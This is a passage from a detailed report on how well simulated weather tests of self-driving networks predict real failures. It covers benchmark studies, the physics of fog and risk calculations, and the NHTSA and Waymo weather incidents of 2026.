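where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². At the Udacity car's top speed of 13.4 metres per second, the tightest possible bend has a radius of about 23 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and 92 metres on snow (μ = 0.2). A network could steer perfectly around a 50-metre bend in simulated snow, while a real car with the same steering would slide off.

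Darkness is the main case where the simulator may be harder than a real road. A real car has headlights, and its camera can compensate for low light by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal. Stocco and colleagues describe neither camera adjustment.

These omissions probably make simulated night driving harder than the real thing, and simulated rain and snow easier. In the extreme benchmark, the two errors can partly cancel out. The moderate benchmark has no night runs, so its omissions mostly make it too easy. A network that fails in the moderate benchmark's light snow would probably also fail on a real snow-covered road, unless the rendered flakes are unrealistically large or dense.

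### The same tests on a small physical car

*Mind the Gap!* compares a 1:16-scale Donkey Car with a simulated copy. The physical track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and the researchers built the virtual one from a photograph of it. They matched the two cameras' position, field of view and frame rate, and both cars drove at up to 5 km/h.

The experiment tested three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each was trained once on 30 real laps and once on 30 simulated laps, so the physical and simulated cars had networks with the same structure but different learned weights. All six networks then drove 50 laps in nominal conditions without leaving the track.

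For the main test, the researchers altered the camera images as the cars drove, using 19 kinds of disturbance at five strengths. Each of the three networks drove one simulated and one physical lap at each setting, which gave 285 pairs of laps. The fog, frost, snow and rain were added to the images, so the physical track stayed dry. The table adds up the published results for all three networks.

| Disturbance | Pairs of laps | Failed in simulation | Failed on the physical car |
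|---|---|---|---|
| Painted weather | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 33% | 22% |
| All | 285 | 69% | 72% |

The overall failure rates are only three percentage points apart, partly because larger differences cancel out. The simulator underestimated failures by 24 points when the brightness, contrast or colour changed, and overestimated them by 11 points when the image quality fell.

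The researchers report that 58 percent of the pairs had the same severity score. The physical car did worse in 27 percent, and the simulated car did worse in 15 percent. The score is 0 for a successful lap, 2 to 6 if the car left the track but recovered, and 11 to 15 if it did not recover, with more points for failing earlier in the lap. A pair therefore counts as a mismatch if the two cars left the track in neighbouring sectors and did not recover.

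Agreement on whether the car failed at all was higher. Among 86 settings in which the simulated car succeeded, the physical car failed in 25, or 29 percent. Combining these figures with the totals above suggests that about nine in ten simulated failures also occurred on the physical car. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's tables differ by two in their counts of simulated successes.

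A simulated failure was thus much better evidence than a simulated pass. Monte Carlo dropout made the passes more informative. The researchers selected for physical testing the 42 of 86 simulated passes with above-median disagreement between predictions. These included 21 of the 25 physical failures.

The networks' rankings in simulation only partly matched their rankings on the physical car. Averaged over all disturbances, DAVE-2 had the least severe failures and Epoch the most severe in both settings. Under changes in brightness, contrast and colour, however, Epoch was the worst network in simulation but the best on the physical car, where it completed 5 of its 15 laps while DAVE-2 and Chauffeur completed one each. With so few laps and separately trained networks, this reversal could be due to chance or training. It is still a reason to be careful with rankings from the extreme benchmark,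 where most of the difficulty may come from the light.

### Images, movement and agreement between simulators

A physical car may behave differently because its camera images differ from simulated ones or because it moves differently. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these causes by running an end-to-end network and a modular system in four set-ups:

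- a simulated car with simulated images
- a physical car with simulated images
- a physical car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data
- a physical car with only real sensor data

In the second and third set-ups, infrared cameras tracked the physical car and sent its position to the simulator, so the virtual scene moved with it. The first and second set-ups differ in how the car moves, and the second and fourth differ in what its sensors record.

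In these tests, differences in sensor data affected the driving more than differences in movement. Adding virtual objects to real images gave results closer to fully real driving than either form of simulated image did. This suggests that making a simulator's steering and tyres more realistic would not be enough to make its failures match real ones. But the tests took place on dry indoor floors, and movement could matter more on ice.

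In the third set-up, an experimenter could also blend rendered snowflakes into the physical car's live camera image, in the same way as the virtual obstacles. The test would then include a real lens, lighting and steering delays, although the road would still be dry and free of snow.

Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than a physical test. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines results from two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, and uses a third, Donkey Car, as a stand-in for the physical car. It justifies the stand-in by the finding that simulated and physical Donkey Cars have statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles. But in *Mind the Gap!*, the simulated and physical cars differed in their distance from the lane centre for all three networks, even though their steering angles were similar. The physical car also corrected its steering more often and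 more sharply. Similar steering angles therefore do not show that the simulated car will leave the road in the same places as the physical one.

### More realistic physics for fog

One way to narrow the gap is to calculate how weather affects each sensor. In *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) did this for lidar in fog. They note that fog in existing simulators changes only the camera images. A car with both sensors could therefore drive through thick simulated fog using lidar that works as if the air were clear, which would make the test too easy.

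Their model calculates the share of a laser pulse that survives a one-way trip of length R:

T = e^(−αR)

Here α measures how strongly the fog weakens the light. The laser pulse travels out and back, so the fog multiplies its strength by T². In the earlier example, fog let through half the light every 20 metres. An object 40 metres away would keep a quarter of its contrast in a camera image, but the fog would let through only a sixteenth of the laser light over the round trip.

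The fog droplets also reflect some of the pulse. The simulated lidar records an object where the strongest reflection came from. If the reflection from the fog is stronger than the one from a car ahead, the lidar records a false point in the fog and loses the real point on the car.

Detailed rendering can also slow the simulator down. If the simulator takes two seconds to produce one second of fog, driving software that follows an ordinary clock can make twice as many decisions per simulated second as it could on the road. Li and colleagues therefore synchronise the software's clock with the simulator's.

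In 100 tests, the search program found about four times as many dangerous situations as DriveFuzz, an earlier tool. Both programs used the same simulation set-up, so the comparison shows that the search was better but doesn't show whether the fog was realistic. Testing that would require comparing the simulated lidar readings with measurements in real fog, then checking whether the same errors made a physical car fail.

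### Learning what bad weather looks like

Image translation learns the appearance of weather from photographs instead of calculating it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it in *DeepRoad* to turn real sunny driving images into snowy and rainy ones. They objected that earlier tools drew rain as a group of lines over the picture, whereas real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the image.

DeepRoad was trained on sunny Udacity road recordings and on YouTube frames of heavy snow and hard rain, 1,000 of each. It did not need sunny and snowy pictures of the same place. One part of the program translates an image into the new weather, and another is trained to distinguish the result from a real picture of that weather. Translating the image back must also approximately restore the original. The researchers removed frames showing windshield wipers, so the generated rain images lack wipers,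 a normal part of driving in rain.

They then compared the steering angles that a network predicted for each original and its translated version, and counted

Σ [ |angle for original − angle for translated image| > ε ]

where ε is the largest difference they accepted and each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. They found thousands of inconsistencies in three driving networks. But none of the predictions steered a car, so the test could not show how many would have led to a failure. It also assumed that the correct steering stays roughly the same in snow, which may be wrong on a slippery road.

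*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added image generation to closed-loop tests. Diffusion models create a picture by removing noise in steps, usually guided by a text description. Here they changed the images the network received, while the Udacity simulator still calculated how the car moved. The researchers left out rain and snow because reduced grip could change the correct steering, but they included conditions such as night, dust storm and winter.

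The study compared three methods. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road pixels and redraws everything else. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then lightly redraws the whole image, guided by the edges in the original.

Diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image and could make consecutive images look very different. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the models' output to train a faster network for each condition and method. These networks took 12 milliseconds per image, and a test run using them took 16.0 minutes, compared with 15.7 minutes without altered images.

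The researchers ran 108 simulations, testing four driving networks in nine conditions with each method. The cars failed 600 times, about 20 times as often as in the simulator's own night and weather conditions.

| Driving network | Simulator's own conditions | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 7 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 11 | 104 | 11 | 14 |
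| Epoch | 5 | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 8 | 49 | 33 | 46 |
| Total failures | 31 | 411 | 97 | 92 |

Over two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, whose images human judges found the least realistic. With the most realistic method, inpainting with refinement, the cars failed 92 times in 36 simulations, or about 2.6 times per run. If each network was run once in each of the simulator's own night, rain, snow and fog conditions, the 31 failures there amount to 1.9 per run. The advantage of realistic generated images would then be much smaller than the factor of 20 suggests.

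The ranking of the networks also depended on the method. The vision transformer, a newer type of image network, had the fewest failures with instruction editing and the most with inpainting and refinement. At least one of these rankings must therefore be wrong for real roads.

Retraining on generated images reduced failures in the simulator's own conditions by 35.2 percent on average, and by up to 81.7 percent in fog. The generated images therefore helped the networks handle rendered weather, but this does not show that they prepared the networks for real weather.

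The method also worked in CARLA with InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and lidar. With altered camera images, InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, compared with none in the original scenes. The lidar data stayed the same, so these tests could not reveal weather problems in that sensor.

### When the generator changes the road

A generated image may widen the road, add a junction or turn a straight road into a bend, which are errors that rendered rain cannot introduce. If the network follows the false bend, the simulated car leaves the real course of the road, and the test records a failure even though the network steered correctly for the image it received.

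Baresi and colleagues check whether altering an image has changed the shape of the road. A separate network marks the road in the original and altered images, and they reject the altered image if the two shapes score below 0.9 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed about 48 percent of images from instruction editing, 12 percent from inpainting with refinement, and under 1 percent from inpainting.

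They compared the check with human judgements of whether the road was the same in 108 image pairs. At least two-thirds of the judges agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People judged the road unchanged | People judged the road changed |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The reported 3 percent error is the share of all 87 pairs in which the check accepted a changed road. Of the 51 images it accepted, 6 percent showed a changed road, and it missed 13 percent of the changed roads. These figures leave out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which may have been the hardest to check.

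A distant bend may cover only a few percent of the road's pixels, so moving it might barely lower the similarity score, even though the car will soon have to follow the bend.

The check may also reject realistic images of bad weather. Thick fog or darkness should hide part of the road. If the checking network can no longer detect that part, the similarity falls and the check may reject the image, even though the generator rendered the weather correctly. The images that pass would then show milder weather than the prompt described.

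Inpainting keeps the road in place better than the other methods because it doesn't alter the road's pixels, but it also changes the weather least because the road stays sunlit. DAVE-2 receives mostly the part of the image below the horizon, so a redrawn night sky would change little of its input. Consistent with this, the measured distance from the training images rose only from 0.067 in familiar conditions to 0.078 in unfamiliar ones with inpainting, but from 0.074 to 0.218 with instruction editing.

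Generative world models learn to produce the whole stream of driving images. Baresi and colleagues discuss GAIA-1, which generates driving scenes, and UniSim, which turns one recorded drive into a simulation that responds to the car's commands. They object that these models have no separate physics and learn from recordings without crashes or cars leaving the road, so a simulated crash may not follow the path of a real one.

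This objection dates from 2024 and may not apply equally to newer world models. A developer could test a newer model by giving it the seconds before a real failure and checking whether it reproduces the car's path. For weather tests, they would also need to check that the road stays in the same place when the car approaches a bend from a different position, since small changes from image to image could add up to a false course.

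### Failure rates, kinds of failure and rankings

A simulator can help engineers find a weakness without predicting how often it will cause a failure on the road. To predict that rate, the simulator would have to match real driving in the same weather and include each kind of weather as often as it occurs. The weather benchmarks do not aim to reproduce how often each kind occurs, and the Donkey Car results show large errors even when the simulated and physical cars receive the same disturbance.

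Different simulators can also give very different failure rates, as the PerturbationDrive experiments with painted snow showed. An engineer with a result from only one simulator could not tell how often a full-size car would fail in snow.

The evidence moderately supports using simulation to find harsh conditions worth testing physically. Painted weather caused many failures on both the simulated and the physical Donkey Car, and most simulated failures recurred on the physical car. However, with failure rates of 93 percent of laps in one environment and 88 percent in the other, the results would agree on about 83 percent of laps by chance alone, so the high agreement is weak evidence that both cars failed for the same reason.

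Road data from harsh weather are also scarce, because operators often stop driving in it. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues report that Mcity, a self-driving shuttle at the University of Michigan, stopped operating when rain or snow required its wipers to run continuously, so its service records include no driving in heavier weather.

The evidence for mild conditions is even weaker. Twelve of the simulated laps with painted weather used the mildest level, but only four laps succeeded across all levels, so at least eight of the mildest laps failed. This left few mild conditions in which to compare the two cars. The experiment cannot show whether a network that begins to fail at 60 percent simulated rain would also cope with light real rain, or whether two networks would begin to fail in the same order in simulated and real weather.

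An experimenter could test this with a small car and artificial rain or fog of measured strength. Each trained network would drive repeated laps at each strength, both on the physical track and in a simulated copy of it. The simulator would be useful for comparing networks if those that failed first in simulation also failed first on the physical track, even if the strength at which they failed differed between the two.

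## Which matters more for safety, rare extreme weather or common moderate weather?

Moderate weather can cause more failures in total than extreme weather, even if each mile driven in extreme weather is far more dangerous, because cars drive in moderate weather so much more. Which matters more for a particular car depends on how often it drives in each condition, how often it fails there and how much harm a failure does. The simulator tests measure only how often it fails.

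### Adding up the risk

An engineer can combine the three quantities in a sum over all conditions:

R = Σ (w × λ × h)

Here w is the share of miles driven in a condition, λ is the number of failures per mile in that condition, and h is the average harm per failure. In this invented example, every failure is equally harmful:

| Condition | Share of miles | Miles per failure | Failures per million miles driven |
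|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny and dry | 89.9% | 100,000 | 9 |
| Moderate rain | 10% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Extreme weather | 0.1% | 500 | 2 |

A mile in extreme weather is 20 times as dangerous as a mile in moderate rain, but moderate rain is 100 times as common, so it causes five times as many failures. Halving the failure rate in moderate rain would prevent five failures per million miles, while eliminating failures in extreme weather would prevent only two.

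Crash statistics can mislead if they omit the share of miles driven in bad weather. Waymo (2019), the robotaxi company, cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21 percent of the country's crashes. Suppose that figure covers every crash in bad weather. If 10 percent of miles are driven in bad weather, the crash rate per mile is about 2.4 times as high as in good weather. If 20 percent are, the rate is only 6 percent higher.

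A severity sweep also needs weighting by how common each level is. Take the two invented networks from the discussion of failure curves, A with a gradual rise in failures and B with a sudden one, and suppose each level of rain is half as common as the level below it:

| Network | Failed laps, all levels equally common | Failed laps, lighter rain more common | Share of those failures in rain of 60% or more |
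|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 6.8% | 33% |
| B | 50% | 3.2% | 92% |

Network A is now more than twice as risky as Network B, because it sometimes fails in the light rain that it meets most often. Rain of 60 percent or more makes up only 3 percent of these laps, but it causes almost all of B's failures. An engineer should therefore work on light and medium rain for A and on heavy rain for B.

Nobody can yet do this calculation for the real moderate benchmark, because its failures at each level are unpublished and its percentages do not correspond to measured rain.

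### When rare weather matters more

In the first example, extreme weather becomes the larger risk if a failure in it does more than five times as much harm as a failure in moderate weather. That is possible. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. The car was empty, but a passenger could have drowned. Extreme weather can also make a failure less harmful if the car slows down. A car that slows from 30 to 15 mph in a snowstorm has a quarter of the energy if it hits something.

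A storm can also stop many cars at once. Suppose a city has one recovery crew, which takes an hour to clear each car. If one car fails on each of 100 days, the cars block the road for 100 hours in total. If all 100 fail in the same storm, the first waits one hour and the last waits 100, for a total of 5,050 hours, or about 50 times as much obstruction from the same number of failures.

The weather incidents of 2026 were much smaller than this. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five Waymo cars became stuck on flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November. One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff moved it remotely. In Atlanta in May, one storm caught at least two Waymo cars, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta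 and Texas* (2026).

Other causes have stopped more cars at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions at least a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu that stopped in traffic in one city, and Waymo cars that halted during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had its cars park during the power cut and brought them back in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. These events show that cars with the same software can fail together, but not how likely a storm is to cause a failure on that scale.

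### The operational design domain

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to drive. It can limit the roads, the speed, the time of day and the weather. Waymo (2022) says its weather measurements help it define these limits.

The car must drive safely within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to handle. If it leaves the ODD, it must detect the change and either stop safely or hand over to a person. A driver-assistance system can hand over to the driver, but a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to stop by itself.

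The boundary splits the risk sum in two. Inside it, the failure rates in each kind of weather count as before. Outside it, the number of failures depends on how often the car crosses the boundary and whether it responds:

failures outside = crossings × share missed × share of misses that end in failure

If a car crosses the weather boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) 50 times per million miles, misses 10 percent of the crossings and fails after half of those misses, it fails 50 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 times per million miles. A stricter weather limit reduces failures inside the ODD but makes the car cross the boundary more often. Each extra stop also carries some danger, particularly on a fast road.

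Graded tests help locate the boundary. Network B, for example, has less than a 5 percent chance of failing per lap in up to about 49 percent rain, so an engineer who accepts that risk could set the limit there.

If the rain was getting heavier, the car would have to react well before that point. In the Udacity weather loop, rain can strengthen by 3.3 percentage points a second. If a car needs ten seconds to notice, decide and stop, the rain could rise by 33 points in that time, so the car would have to begin at 16 percent to stop before the rain reached 49 percent. Real rain usually builds up more slowly, but a car can leave a tunnel and meet a downpour within a second. No safety margin helps then, and the car has to stop in conditions it cannot drive in for long.

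Extreme tests go beyond the boundary, where a timely warning or a controlled stop counts as a success. DAVE-2 only steers, so the extreme benchmark can test only the warning.

### Late warnings in Tesla's driver assistance

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system detects when its cameras no longer have a clear view of the road. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. When NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, it had reports of four crashes in reduced visibility.

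NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the agency's review in March 2026, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began to remove radar from the system in mid-2021 and introduced a program to detect degraded camera performance. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this program either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In some of them, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

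Tesla later updated the program. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the case to its next stage, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

The conditions in these crashes are hard to classify as either rare and extreme or common and moderate, because a common condition can still affect a camera's image severely. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common", and a low sun can dazzle a camera on any clear day. Neither Udacity benchmark tests glare or dust, and both treat sunshine as the easy case.

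The letter also defines reduced visibility as a condition that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about rain and night, which make up much of the simulator tests. The investigation and the tests overlap most clearly on fog.

The nine crashes are also not enough to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD each month, but not for the miles driven in fog or glare, so Tesla's answer would not give the share of miles driven in those conditions, which is needed for the risk sum. The true number of crashes may be higher, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

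The alert may be part of the problem. According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook real warnings. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

Tesla's public statements place almost no weather limits on FSD. NHTSA's letter lists a post in which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and another in which Tesla claimed that FSD could drive in whiteouts. NHTSA asks whether each statement matches what the system can do.

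A new version of FSD began to reach some drivers in November 2026. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better speed control in bad weather and better avoidance of deep standing water, but give no results by type of weather. According to the notes, the software also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes, which could make a late warning more dangerous.

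### Waymo's weather limits

Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars already drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. They use cameras, radar and lidar, and have heated, self-cleaning sensors. Waymo told AccuWeather in May 2026 that the cars can handle heavy rain, but that it may pause service in intense rain or when flash floods are possible. Waymo gives no rainfall rate or visibility in metres in these statements, so outsiders cannot compare these limits with test conditions.

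The flood in San Antonio led Waymo to tighten its limits. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. The car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep but wrongly drove on at reduced speed, whereas Tesla's system often failed to detect the problem in time.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD). From 20 April, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

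On 20 May an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in Atlanta and stood there for about an hour. Quartz's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta service* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the roads flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses these alerts, among other signals, to prepare its cars. The incident is evidence that a weather limit based on forecasts can fail without warning, and that a car also needs to recognise deep water itself. The April restrictions did not necessarily fail, since they applied only to faster roads.

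After the Atlanta flood and with more storms forecast, Waymo paused service in six cities. In San Francisco on 18 November, it reduced its fleet and then stopped service after 11 a.m., but cars still got stuck. Five days later it stopped at 4 a.m., before the next storm (*Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Pausing early reduces the share of miles driven in extreme weather almost to zero, but if passengers drive themselves instead, some of the risk moves to other cars.

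Neither Udacity benchmark includes standing water, so a network could pass every level of a rain sweep and still drive into a flood. The amount of rain in the air is a poor measure of standing water. San Francisco's centre received 58.7 millimetres on 18 November, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae. That averages only 2.4 millimetres an hour over 24 hours, less than the lightest rain in the lidar tests by Delecki and colleagues. The rain fell mainly in the morning, so the actual rate was higher for a time, but water collecting on the streets stopped the cars.

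Waymo has less experience of snow. It launched in Denver in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that it was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions. Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, reports that Denver was warm and dry the winter before the launch, so the company collected experience in snowier cities instead. Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, adds that it was working on where to pick up and drop off passengers among piles of snow.

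By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. It does not say how often its cars failed in snow. If they had driven 50,000 snowy miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on their failure rate would be about 3/50,000, or one failure per 17,000 miles. Waymo would need about 300,000 snowy miles without a failure to show that its cars are as safe in snow as on the sunny road in the first example, which had one failure per 100,000 miles. Waymo also tests on closed courses and in simulation, where it does not have to wait for snow.

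### What the rules ask of weather testing

NHTSA's letter uses terms defined in SAE J3016 (2021), an engineering standard. One of them, "object and event detection and response", covers both noticing a hazard and acting on it, which can mean a fallback such as stopping if the car cannot continue. By this definition, a car that detects a flooded lane but drives into it fails as much as one that never detects it. The definitions don't specify how much fog a manufacturer should test in.

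The letter comes closer to a weather test by asking Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures their relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in strength, Tesla must give the visibility range, fog density or a similar measure. Tests at several levels of visibility, measured in metres, would provide this kind of answer.

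NHTSA also asks which conditions make FSD hand over to the driver, and how long each step takes:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to continue
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system switches off

These delays use up the lead time that a monitor provides. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres per second. If the system recognises fog after one second, alerts the driver one second later and the driver takes two seconds to react, the car travels 116 metres before the driver brakes. If visibility is 80 metres, the car could by then have hit a stationary vehicle that was out of sight when the fog began.

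The letter requests the thresholds used by the programs that detect poor visibility, along with their numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. It also asks whether changes that reduced false braking caused more missed hazards. Researchers face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards when they set a monitor's threshold in the simulator.

The letter sets no minimum detection distance or maximum delay. If Tesla has no measurements for fog, it can submit comparable test data or, if it has none, explain how it expects the system to perform. US law requires Tesla to answer, with fines of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, but the letter does not require Tesla to have tested FSD in fog before selling it. The Waymo recall report also contains no weather test. It describes the defect and the new restrictions but leaves the field for the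 cause blank.
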